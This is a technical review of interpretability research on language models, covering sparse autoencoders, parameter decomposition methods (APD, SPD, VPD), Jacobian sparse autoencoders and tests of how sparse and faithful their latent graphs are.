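Bushnaq also constructed an example in which no single dictionary gives a sparse graph. A language model has directions for 1,000 animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", packed into a space of 50 dimensions. Fifty attribute directions, such as "size" and "furriness", span the same space, and each animal is a particular setting of the attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. The activation vector then has two complete descriptions:

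$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j f'_j.$$

If the nodes are animals, a fact about elephants has one incoming edge, but a circuit that reads "size" has up to 1,000 small edges that matter collectively. If the nodes are attributes, the "size" circuit is simple, but the elephant fact needs about 50 edges.

Putting all 1,050 directions into the dictionary would make all the circuits look dense. The sum over animals and the sum over attributes each already equal the whole activation vector, so adding them gives $2a$. Halving every coefficient restores the total, but then every latent has half the value of the variable that the model's circuits read. A circuit for elephants would get half its input from the elephant latent and half from the attribute latents, and a circuit for size would get half from the size latent and half from the latents of whichever animals are active.

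A commenter objected that "elephant" in this example is only a name for a bundle of attributes, so a good dictionary should contain only the attributes. Otherwise, the commenter said, the model could not represent a tiny elephant. Bushnaq replied that the model can add "tiny" to "elephant" with some interference, on the order of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. He also said that a graph of attributes would stay tangled wherever a circuit responds to one particular animal. He added that, by the commenter's logic, one could call neurons the real units, since every feature is a combination of neurons.

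The example is hypothetical. Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common because separate circuits have little reason to share a set of directions. If he is right, graphs of latents are dense partly because they use one dictionary for the whole activation space.

### Replies

Several commenters accepted the examples but rejected the conclusion. One argued that in the curve and colour examples the SAE finds the right features but breaks them down differently from how the model uses them. A researcher can recover the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". Being able to analyse a computation at several levels of detail may even be an advantage.

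Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that all of this also holds for neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, and every feature is some combination of neurons, yet a description in neurons explains little. They said that working out the model's features from its later computation is the whole task, and that anyone who needs information about that computation has conceded that activations alone do not reveal the features.

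The commenter was not persuaded, and said that knowing which human concepts a model represents, even without knowing their exact structure, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. I find this the best reply because it separates two goals. It supports using SAEs to learn what a model represents, which is enough for some kinds of monitoring, but it gives no reason to expect few edges between SAE latents.

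Other commenters proposed testing whether the model uses a latent by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. The reply was that changing a direction merely close to a true feature would also affect the output, and that nobody knows exactly what the ideal effect should be. Another commenter countered that identical weights can be safe on one kind of input and unsafe on another, so safety cannot be judged from the weights without knowing what the data means.

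Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that their argument was not conclusive. The examples show that decomposing activations can fail in these ways, but how often it does so in real models is an empirical question.

### Readable latents in random networks

An experiment from the same month bears on the first example, in which activations carry structure that the model never uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the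 rest. In a third, they used the weights from before the first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

To score a latent, one language model writes an explanation of the text that activates the latent. A language model then sees passages with marked tokens and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are correct. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores distinguished trained from random networks.

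Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most concepts are absent from most passages, and that a random network preserves or even amplifies this sparsity.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in trained and randomised models differed in how widely their activations spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In randomised models it tended to be lower and did not grow, so many latents detected only one token or a few. The automatic scores did not reflect this difference. The experiment therefore undermines those scores as evidence that a latent plays a part in the computation, but it does not imply that the latents of trained models are artefacts. Connections between latents may be more informative. A month later, Farnik and colleagues found that Jacobians between latents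 could be made sparser in trained transformers than in random ones.

### Splitting the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq listed several ways to give a decomposition more information about the model. One is to decompose several layers together and penalise the connections between their features. Another is to use transcoders or end-to-end SAEs, which draw on more of the model than one layer's activations, though they agreed that plain transcoders still have the problems of unused data structure and of composition. The third is to decompose the weights directly, since they contain the whole function the model computes.

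Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried this with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They agreed that SAE training gives no reason to expect sparse connections between latents.

APD treats all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and approximates it as a sum of components, $\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$, each the same size as $\theta$. APD trains the components to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means that they add up to the original weights, minimal means that few of them are needed on any one input, and simple means that each involves few layers and few directions. APD approximates simplicity with a penalty on the singular values of each component's matrices (the strengths of the separate directions along which a matrix acts).

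For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It keeps the components with the largest contributions, sums them into a reduced weight vector, and runs the network again with only those weights. The loss penalises any difference between this output and the original one.

A toy model compresses five sparse input features into two dimensions with a $2 \times 5$ matrix $W$, then reconstructs them with the transpose of $W$ and a ReLU. If only feature 3 is present, with value 0.8, then $Wx$ is 0.8 times the third column of $W$, and the other columns contribute nothing. The natural components are therefore the five columns, one for each feature. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, cannot find them because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions. APD found all five, with an average cosine similarity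 of 0.998 to the true columns, although the components were about 11 percent too short.

In a harder toy model, 50 neurons learn the function $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, even though every function used several neurons and the neurons served several functions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues then switched off half the components at random. The output changed a lot when this removed the component for the active input, but barely changed otherwise. Some components partly served a second function, and this error became more common when the team spread the neurons over two layers.

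APD was impractical beyond toy models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method recovered the right components only when its settings, including the number of components to keep on each input, were within a narrow range.

### Random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small ones. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

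$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is in the incoming activation and writes that amount along $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

SPD also drops the gradient estimate. A small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, and training multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

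$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

If a subcomponent's importance $g_c$ is 1, its mask is always 1 and it stays in full. If $g_c = 0$, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The loss requires the masked network to reproduce the original output, and a separate penalty pushes all the importances toward zero. A subcomponent can therefore have low importance only if removing any amount of it, in any combination with the others, leaves the output unchanged.

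This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. If two parts cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one ruins it. SPD's rule counts both as important. The rule also discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition replaced one general mechanism with many narrow copies and marked only one copy as needed on each input, random masks would partly switch on the others and make the output wrong.

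On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, SPD matched the true columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost no shrinkage. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves the two-dimensional vector unchanged, in the middle of the network. A transcoder could keep splitting this map into finer latents. SPD used two subcomponents for it, the fewest that can add up to a rank-two matrix. APD failed on this model.

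SPD also corrected an APD result. In the 100-function model, APD had split the MLP's output matrix into roughly one component per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all in use together, in effect one component of rank 50. APD's split was wrong because it imposed a sparsity that the computation did not have. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute this to a poor choice for the number of active components in the APD run. With too strong a penalty on importances, SPD also split the output matrix into about 100 parts, but its reconstruction error rose, which made the mistake detectable.

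### From toy models to language models

Random masks rarely produce the worst combination of ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added masks optimised to damage the output as much as possible within the range that the importances allow. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens, to discourage one subcomponent from combining unrelated functions. They applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text.

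VPD decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents that were ever in use. On average, 205 of them (2.1 percent) were important at a given token position. The table shows the prediction loss for different ways of running the decomposed model. Its last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the original model had reached the same loss.

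| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each subcomponent at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model back to an early stage of its training, so the 205 subcomponents leave out much of what the model learned. Robustness to worst-case masks was also limited. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the optimiser took 20 steps to find damaging masks, and 25 when it took 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimiser can exploit random interference that almost never matters in practice, but they do not know how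 much robustness is enough.

There is better evidence that the pieces are not an artefact of dictionary size. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use in the same model grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD also reconstructed the model better than transcoders at equal sparsity, but VPD was trained on the model's output and the transcoders on each layer's output. When the objectives matched, VPD no longer had a clear advantage.

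The method also covers attention, which transcoders for MLP layers leave out. In one layer, a pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction destroyed this behaviour in several attention heads at once. One of the two was important on 97 percent of tokens and the other on almost 100 percent, so the average of 205 includes some subcomponents that are nearly always in use. In a post announcing the work, the team wrote that adversarial ablation had seemed important for identifying the nodes that matter, and that this casts some doubt on circuits found by other kinds of ablation.

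Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the compute required by decomposing only the mechanisms the model uses on a chosen set of inputs and grouping everything else into one large component. For CSS, the language that styles web pages, they extracted 1,638 subcomponents from the same four-layer model with about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but failed on other languages.

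They also studied a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", two Python conventions. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model swap the completions, with little effect on other text. The training had not optimised for such a swap, so this is strong evidence that these subcomponents carry the association. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, however, that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

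Full decompositions are much less reproducible than the targeted runs on the two Python phrases. Between two runs of VPD with different random seeds, the average best-match cosine similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. One would expect higher similarity if parameter decomposition recovered the model's own parts exactly.

### Bringing the activations back

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted method avoids the problem of scale. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tests VPD at scale, on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B (about eight billion parameters). A language model was asked to pick out the one passage in five that did not belong to a given component, so guessing scores 0.20. It scored 0.37 on VPD's components from GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 and 0.22 on those from the two larger models.

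Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It learns one sparse code that has to reconstruct the residual stream, and each latent in the code switches one rank-one weight component on or off. The components must reproduce the matrix's output directly, whereas VPD learns from its components' effect on the model's final predictions. Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that activations are needed to choose among them. In their framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition.

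Removing the components that most affected a chosen feature also had more specific effects under Cao and colleagues' method than under VPD. But they defined those features with a separately trained SAE, so the test assumes that SAE latents are the right targets, which Chughtai and Bushnaq dispute. The passage test has limits too, because it is an automatic readability score, and the random-network results show that such a score establishes little alone. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's ablation losses, which had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their components therefore lose the protection against splitting that comes from ablating in any combination. Still, VPD's near-chance scores on the larger models are a serious problem for the claim that weight decomposition scales, unless better tuning of VPD would raise them.

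### What is sparse in a parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is sparse when each input needs only a few pieces of the weights, which is different from a graph having few edges. This sparsity concerns computation, because the pieces help turn one activation into the next, whereas active latents are parts of the activations themselves. A rank-one piece is also simple, since it reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

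Unlike a list of local edges, this sparsity is connected to global descriptions of the model, through the ablation rule. Suppose the subcomponents in $S_1$ are enough for one input and those in $S_2$ are enough for another. The extra subcomponents in $S_2$ are unimportant on the first input, so leaving them on should do no harm there. The union of the two sets should then work on both inputs, and one could build an account of the whole model from accounts of single inputs. So far this holds only in part, because VPD is weak against stronger adversaries.

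Even when few subcomponents are active, they can interact densely. If several feed the same neuron, its output depends on all of them together because of the nonlinearity. With 205 subcomponents in use at a position, up to about 21,000 pairs might interact. A preliminary analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that the interactions at neurons are simpler than the worst case, perhaps because subcomponents that interact with many others are hard to ablate, but they call this far from definitive. They also describe the number of parameters in use as only a proxy for how long a description of the computation would be, and have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

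## Jacobian sparse autoencoders (February 2025)

Farnik and colleagues at the University of Bristol introduced Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) in February 2025. Parameter decomposition looks for sparse structure in the weights, whereas JSAEs keep SAE latents as the units and aim to make the connections between them sparse. A JSAE consists of two SAEs, one for an MLP layer's input and one for its output, trained together with a loss that penalises connections between their latents. The MLP's computation therefore influences which latents the SAEs learn, which partly answers the objection Chughtai and Bushnaq raised a month earlier.

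### Why the number of arguments matters

The 32,000 arguments in Farnik and colleagues' comparison with computer code match the size of a typical dictionary, which has 32 latents for each of about 1,000 dimensions. Lucy Farnik gave a fuller argument in a post announcing the paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. She wrote that people understand a complicated system by breaking it into parts and relating each part to a few others, which doesn't work if each part makes sense only through its relations to 100,000 others. A more capable AI wouldn't help, because any explanation it gave would have the same dense connections, whether in words, code or equations. Farnik concluded that interpretability will almost certainly fail unless researchers find a description with sparse connections, and presented JSAEs as a test of whether one exists for MLP layers.

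Farnik described this argument as speculation backed by intuition, and called sparse connections necessary but not sufficient, because the latents also need clear meanings and the sparse graph has to be the one the model uses. The post does not explain how to check whether the model uses that graph.

A function with many arguments can still be easy to understand. A function that averages 32,000 numbers can be explained in one sentence. Farnik's example therefore specifies that the function has no simpler form. This condition is hard to verify, because two dictionaries can have dense connections between them even if two others would have sparse ones.

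Farnik and colleagues also wanted a method that covers everything a layer does. Methods such as that of Marks and colleagues find the circuit for one task at a time and require a person to supply the examples and the metric, but nobody can list every task a language model performs. A JSAE trains on ordinary text, so no one has to specify a task.

### The map and the penalty

Let $f$ be the MLP layer, $d_x$ the decoder of the input SAE and $e_y$ the encoder of the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues define the map from input latents to output latents as

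$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k,$$

which one reads from right to left. This is the familiar chain through the first decoder, the MLP and the second encoder, preceded by a function $\tau_k$ that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The second encoder also keeps only the $k$ largest.

The loss adds three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|.$$

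The first two terms are the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values, on the Jacobian of $f_s$. Dividing by $k^2$, the largest possible number of non-zero entries, turns the sum into an average, so the penalty strength $\lambda$ is roughly comparable across values of $k$. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss trains two separate standard SAEs. Farnik also tried about a dozen other penalties. SCAD seemed slightly better, but the team kept L1 for simplicity. The penalty differs from Jacobian matching, which trains a replacement network to have the same derivatives as the original.

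Farnik and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length one after each training step. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the output SAE's latents and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, without removing any connections. The researchers also feed the MLP the model's real activations. An earlier version used the input SAE's reconstructions instead, which made training unstable because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did.

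The penalty applies to local edges, but the point about 32,000 arguments concerns global ones, so a latent with a low penalty may still have thousands of arguments. Farnik and colleagues' statistics from 10,000 documents suggest that there are many rare connections. In their JSAE for Pythia-410M, among pairs of latents that had a non-zero Jacobian entry on at least one token, the median pair had one on only 6 tokens, while the mean was 119. Counting large entries per token does not show how many such pairs each latent belongs to.

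### From a trillion entries to 1,024

The Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, so the Jacobians for a training batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion. But only the entries between active latents matter. When $k = 32$, there are at most 1,024 of these per token, or about a million per batch.

The function $\tau_k$ at the start of the map makes the other entries exactly zero. It affects the derivatives but not the values, because the input SAE has already kept only $k$ latents. Without $\tau_k$, raising an inactive latent slightly above zero would change the vector that enters the MLP, so the derivative could be non-zero. With it, the raised latent is still too small to be among the $k$ largest, so the MLP's input stays the same.

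The remaining entries follow from the chain rule. A small change in the active input latents changes the MLP's input through the corresponding columns of the first decoder. The matrix $W_1$ carries the change to the neurons, and each neuron multiplies it by the slope $\phi'(z_\ell)$ of the activation function at its current input $z_\ell$. The matrix $W_2$ and the active rows of the second encoder then turn the result into a change in the output latents. In matrix form,

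$$J^{\text{(active)}} = \underbrace{W_y^{\text{enc(active)}}\,W_2}_{k\,\times\, d_{\text{mlp}}}\;\underbrace{\text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)}_{d_{\text{mlp}}\,\times\, d_{\text{mlp}}}\;\underbrace{W_1\,W_x^{\text{dec(active)}}}_{d_{\text{mlp}}\,\times\, k},$$

where $d_{\text{mlp}}$ is the number of neurons.

Each entry is therefore a sum over neurons of three numbers multiplied together: how strongly the input latent drives the neuron, the neuron's slope, and how strongly the output latent reads it. Suppose an input latent drives three ReLU neurons with strengths 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and an output latent reads them with strengths 0.6, −0.5 and 0.2. If the first two neurons are active and the third is not, the entry is $0.30 - 0.20 + 0 = 0.10$. On a token where the second neuron is also off, the entry is 0.30. An entry can be small either because the two latents use different neurons or because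 the contributions of shared neurons cancel, and the penalty does not distinguish these cases.

The formula needs three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need $k$ backward passes. Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs of a JSAE pair and ten of a single standard SAE on Pythia-70M, with 100 million tokens and one graphics card. The pair took 72 minutes on average and the single SAE took 33. Two standard SAEs would have taken 66 minutes, so the Jacobian added only about 6 minutes.

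### Results on the Pythia models

The main experiments used three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Farnik and colleagues trained each JSAE pair on 300 million tokens with $k = 32$. They measured the share of the 1,024 possible entries with absolute values above various small thresholds, averaged over 10 million tokens. JSAEs had far fewer large entries than pairs of standard SAEs.

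At small values of $\lambda$, the SAEs behave like standard ones. At intermediate values, the Jacobian becomes much sparser, while the model's predictions get only slightly worse when the SAEs' output replaces the real activations. Above about 1, reconstruction gets worse and the predictions suffer more. Farnik and colleagues chose 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M.

Almost all the damage at high $\lambda$ occurs in the output SAE, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work. If part of the MLP's output has no sparse description in terms of the input latents, the output SAE can satisfy the penalty only by reconstructing that part less well. The damage might then come from computation that really is dense, but nobody has tested this.

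JSAE latents got about the same automatic interpretability scores as standard SAE latents. Heap and colleagues had found that scores of this kind do not separate trained networks from random ones, so the result shows little more than that the penalty did not make the latents harder to describe.

Farnik and colleagues also looked at the pairs of latents with the largest average Jacobian entries. In one pair, both latents were active on fragments such as "didn" and "couldn", just before "'t". In others, both responded to "non-", to parts of German names, or to text about food service. In a slightly different pair, the input latent was weakly active on "there" and strongly active on a following "may" or "would", while the output latent was active on both words. In most of these examples the two latents respond to the same text, so the connection shows the MLP preserving or re-encoding a property,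 but not combining several properties into a new one, which a reader would most want to understand. Farnik and colleagues called interpreting the pairs subtle and complex, and left it for later. When a commenter wrote that the paper would be more compelling with a clear win on an interpretability metric or a striking example, Farnik agreed.

The Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, for both standard SAEs and JSAEs. The gap was fairly small with standard SAEs. Adding the Jacobian sparsity penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained models than in the random copies, so the penalty seems to reveal structure that training created.

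### Large changes and joint changes

Because a derivative describes only very small changes, a sparse Jacobian does not imply a sparse graph. To measure how much this matters in practice, Farnik and colleagues looked at how one output latent changes as a function of one input latent, with the other input latents held fixed. They varied the input latent from zero up to at least 5, compared with a median activation of 2.5. Of 10,000 such functions, 88 percent were straight lines, 10 percent were zero up to some point and then jumped to a straight line, and 2 percent had some other shape. For a straight line, the slope at one point describes the whole function. Straight lines were more common with JSAEs than with standard SAEs.

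In a second test on Pythia-410M, they subtracted 1 from an input latent and compared the change in the output latent with the Jacobian entry. The two agreed almost exactly for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs. In many of these pairs, both the entry and the change are probably near zero, which makes agreement easy. Most of the other pairs had a near-zero entry and a large change. In these, the input latent was typically just above a jump, so subtracting 1 switched the output latent off.

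These exceptions are few compared with all pairs, but possibly not compared with the edges of a sparse graph. In a similar test on Pythia-70M, 2.1 percent of pairs were exceptions, or about 21 of the 1,024 pairs per token. If a JSAE leaves a few dozen strong connections per token, 21 missed connections are a substantial share.

Both tests change one input latent at a time, so they cannot detect dependences that appear only when several change together. For example, if an output latent equals $x_1 + x_2$ up to a maximum of 1, and both inputs are 1.5, then each derivative is zero. Subtracting 1 from either input, or even setting one of them to zero, leaves the output at 1, as the Jacobian predicts. But setting both to zero switches the output off, so the output depends on both inputs, and neither test would detect this. The random masks of stochastic parameter decomposition are meant to catch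 such cases, but JSAE training has no equivalent.

### Scale

A fixed threshold can also make uniformly small Jacobian entries look sparse. Farnik and colleagues computed the average absolute value of the Jacobian entry for each pair of latents in their JSAEs. The median over pairs was 0.0087 in the middle of Pythia-70M, close to the threshold of 0.01 they often used, and 0.0007 in a later layer of Pythia-410M. The same threshold is much harder to reach in the larger model, so we cannot tell from counts of entries above it alone whether that model's computation is sparser or its derivatives are just smaller.

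Within one model, the penalty clearly lowered the Jacobian's L1 and L2 norms, but the L4 and higher norms, which depend mostly on the largest entries, stayed roughly the same. Farnik and colleagues concluded that the Jacobian had become slightly smaller and much sparser.

The same worry applies to the comparison between trained and random networks. A commenter, jacob_drori, imagined an MLP that training changes only by multiplying its output by a small constant. Counting the Jacobian entries above a threshold would make the trained MLP's computation look sparser, although its structure had not changed. The commenter suggested a scale-independent measure, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, but noted that this would not be enough, because the entries also depend on the units of each direction in the activations.

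For example, suppose two output latents each depend on a different input latent, with derivatives of 0.5. The ratio of L1 to L2 is $1/0.71 \approx 1.41$. If the model's activations are stretched a hundredfold along the second output direction and the SAEs are retrained, the second latent's activations and derivative become a hundred times larger, because decoder directions have length one. The ratio falls to $50.5/50.0 \approx 1.01$, as it would for a much sparser matrix, although each output latent still depends on exactly one input latent. Expressing each entry as the percentage change in the output latent per 1% change in the input latent would cancel such scale factors, as long as the retrained SAEs found the same latents.

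Farnik agreed with much of this. The team had considered dividing by the L2 norm but decided against it because that norm depends too much on the many ordinary entries. Dividing by the L4 norm or the largest entry seemed more promising to Farnik, who also agreed that the comparison with random networks needed more data but did not see it as a central claim. However, in the plain-language summary of the published version, Farnik and colleagues wrote that this comparison suggests that sparsity is something real models learn. The evidence supports the weaker claim that threshold counts are lower in trained models. The penalty's larger gain in trained models does point to learned structure, but that gain is measured with the same kind of count.

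### Whose computation becomes sparse

Another commenter asked whether the method makes the language model's computation sparse or only that of the autoencoders, and why not prune the model's weights instead. JSAE training leaves the model unchanged, including the MLP inside $f_s$, and adjusts only the two dictionaries around that MLP. In the two-dimensional example at the start, replacing dictionary B with dictionary A lowered the sum of absolute Jacobian entries from 2.83 to 2 while the MLP stayed the same. JSAE training similarly searches for coordinates in which the existing computation has few strong connections.

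Pruning removes connections between individual neurons. Each latent is spread over many neurons, so a sparse map between latents can look completely dense as a map between neurons. Pruning would also produce a different model from the one people want to explain.

If both SAEs reconstructed their activations perfectly, sparse connections between their latents would be a fact about the MLP. Real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, so they can also make the Jacobian sparse by leaving out the parts of the activations with dense connections. The output SAE's quality drops at high $\lambda$, which suggests that some of the sparsity there comes from such omissions. It is unknown how much of the sparsity at the recommended settings comes from omissions and how much from better coordinates.

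### When the set of active latents changes

The Jacobian also assumes that an intervention leaves the same latents active. Li tested this in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026), using public Pythia SAEs trained in the standard way, without a Jacobian penalty. Each pair of SAEs covered the residual stream at two successive layers, so the map between them included attention as well as the MLP.

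Before an SAE applies its top-$k$ rule, it gives every latent a score. An attribution graph uses derivatives to predict how the scores change when a researcher alters one earlier latent, and applies those changes only to latents that were already active. Suppose that $k = 2$ and the scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Setting an earlier latent to zero lowers the second score to 2.8 and leaves the others alone. The derivative gives this change in score exactly, so the graph predicts that the second latent falls from 3.0 to 2.8. But the third latent now has the second-highest score, so the second latent actually drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9.

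Li found that setting a single latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the total change, measured by squared size.

Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the scores of all latents, active or not, and then reapplies the top-$k$ rule. On the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, it reduced the median error after zeroing one latent from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error of predicting no change. Most of the improvement came from reselecting the active latents. A version that included every latent but kept the old cutoff did far worse.

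The result need not conflict with the 97.7 percent agreement that Farnik and colleagues reported, because the two tests count different things. Farnik and colleagues weighted all pairs equally and included only output latents that were already active, so their data could not include latents that switched on. Latents that switched off are the exceptions described above. If 2.1 percent of pairs are exceptions and each input latent is paired with 32 active output latents, changing one input latent switches off about 0.7 output latents on average. This roughly matches Li's figures, although the SAEs and interventions differ. A small share of the pairs can therefore account for most of the change.

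The margin graph was less useful than the standard graph for predicting the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted latents into the model, on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb form with the change caused by the real intervention. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the SAE's output changes by more than the model's real activation does. In the real model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the excess remained.

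Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's cutoff, which makes latents compete for $k$ places, a rule the model doesn't have. The one pair of SAEs that Li tested with a ReLU instead of top-$k$ supports this. For that pair, the standard graph's median error was only 0.075, and latents that crossed zero accounted for 5 percent of the change. So a JSAE's Jacobian may describe the MLP reasonably well but still poorly predict which output latents will be active after an intervention.

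Li also found a practical reason to use neither graph when only the new activations matter. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. The margin graph also had a slightly higher error than the standard graph (0.670 against 0.631) when Li set 16 latents to zero at once on the Pythia-70M pair.

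The cutoff also affects comparisons between dictionaries. Li trained SAEs from different random starting points and expressed the graph from one in the latents of another. This recovered 85 percent of the graph, measured by squared size, using all of the second SAE's latents, but only 47 percent using just the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive latents closest to the cutoff closed about three quarters of that gap. Two lists of local edges can therefore look different because slightly different latents made the top $k$, even if the underlying connections are similar.

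### An independent test

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) compared JSAEs with standard top-$k$ SAEs. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, kept only the strongest $n$, and measured the KL divergence between the new predictions and those of the original model. They repeated this for many values of $n$ and used the area under the curve as the score. A low score means that a few connections are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Because the score measures the effect of removing connections, it does not depend on a threshold for Jacobian entries.

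The main test model was a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare's plays. The JSAEs' total score over its four MLP layers was 8.5 percent better than the standard SAEs', but the JSAEs did better only in the two middle layers.

| MLP layer | Standard SAE score | Best JSAE score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 980 | 6,860 | much worse |
| Second | 55,500 | 41,900 | 24.5% better |
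| Third | 156,900 | 141,600 | 9.6% better |
| Fourth | 134,700 | 153,600 | 14.1% worse |

The first layer has little effect on the total because its scores are small. The comparison also favours JSAEs, since Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve penalty strengths for each layer and reported the one that scored best on the same measure. They suggest that they may have missed the best strength, or that the outer layers are harder to make sparse in this way.

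The score counts both reconstruction error and the damage from removing connections. Fillingham and colleagues isolated the second effect by comparing the reduced set of connections with the full set, with the SAEs in place in both cases. In the third layer, this second score fell from 102,700 without a penalty to 9,500 at the strongest penalty, so the JSAE needed far fewer connections to reproduce its own full behaviour. With the same increase in penalty, the original score rose from 156,900 to 402,700, so the sparser JSAE was a much worse description of the model. In the fourth layer, the penalty made even the second score worse at every strength they tried.

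This is the best available evidence on what the Jacobian penalty achieves. The penalty can produce sparse connections in some layers, but their usefulness depends on how much the penalty worsens reconstruction, and the net gain in this small model was modest. Whether larger models behave the same way is untested, because the team's experiments on GPT-2 small did not include JSAEs.

### Beyond a single MLP layer

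Farnik and colleagues described JSAEs as a first step. The method covers one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention. It was written for the older kind of MLP, but most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which two sets of neuron values are multiplied together. Extending the method to these adds one term to the derivative, and they expected this to be fairly easy. However, the finding that most connections are linear may not hold for gated MLPs, because if two factors both depend on the same input latent, their product can contain its square. A commenter also pointed to evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models, and suggested that JSAEs might too.

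Fillingham and colleagues extended the Jacobian to include the skip connection, the path by which the residual stream carries its old contents past the MLP. The active part becomes

$$J = W_y^{\text{enc(active)}}\left(I + W_2\,\text{diag}(\phi')\,W_1\,\text{diag}(h')\right)W_x^{\text{dec(active)}},$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection and $h$ is a normalisation step before the MLP. Standard normalisation, called LayerNorm, rescales a whole vector at once, so every output depends on every input and the derivative is no longer a simple list of slopes. Fillingham and colleagues replaced it with a function that acts on each number separately and fine-tuned their small model to use it. The formula therefore applies to a slightly altered model.

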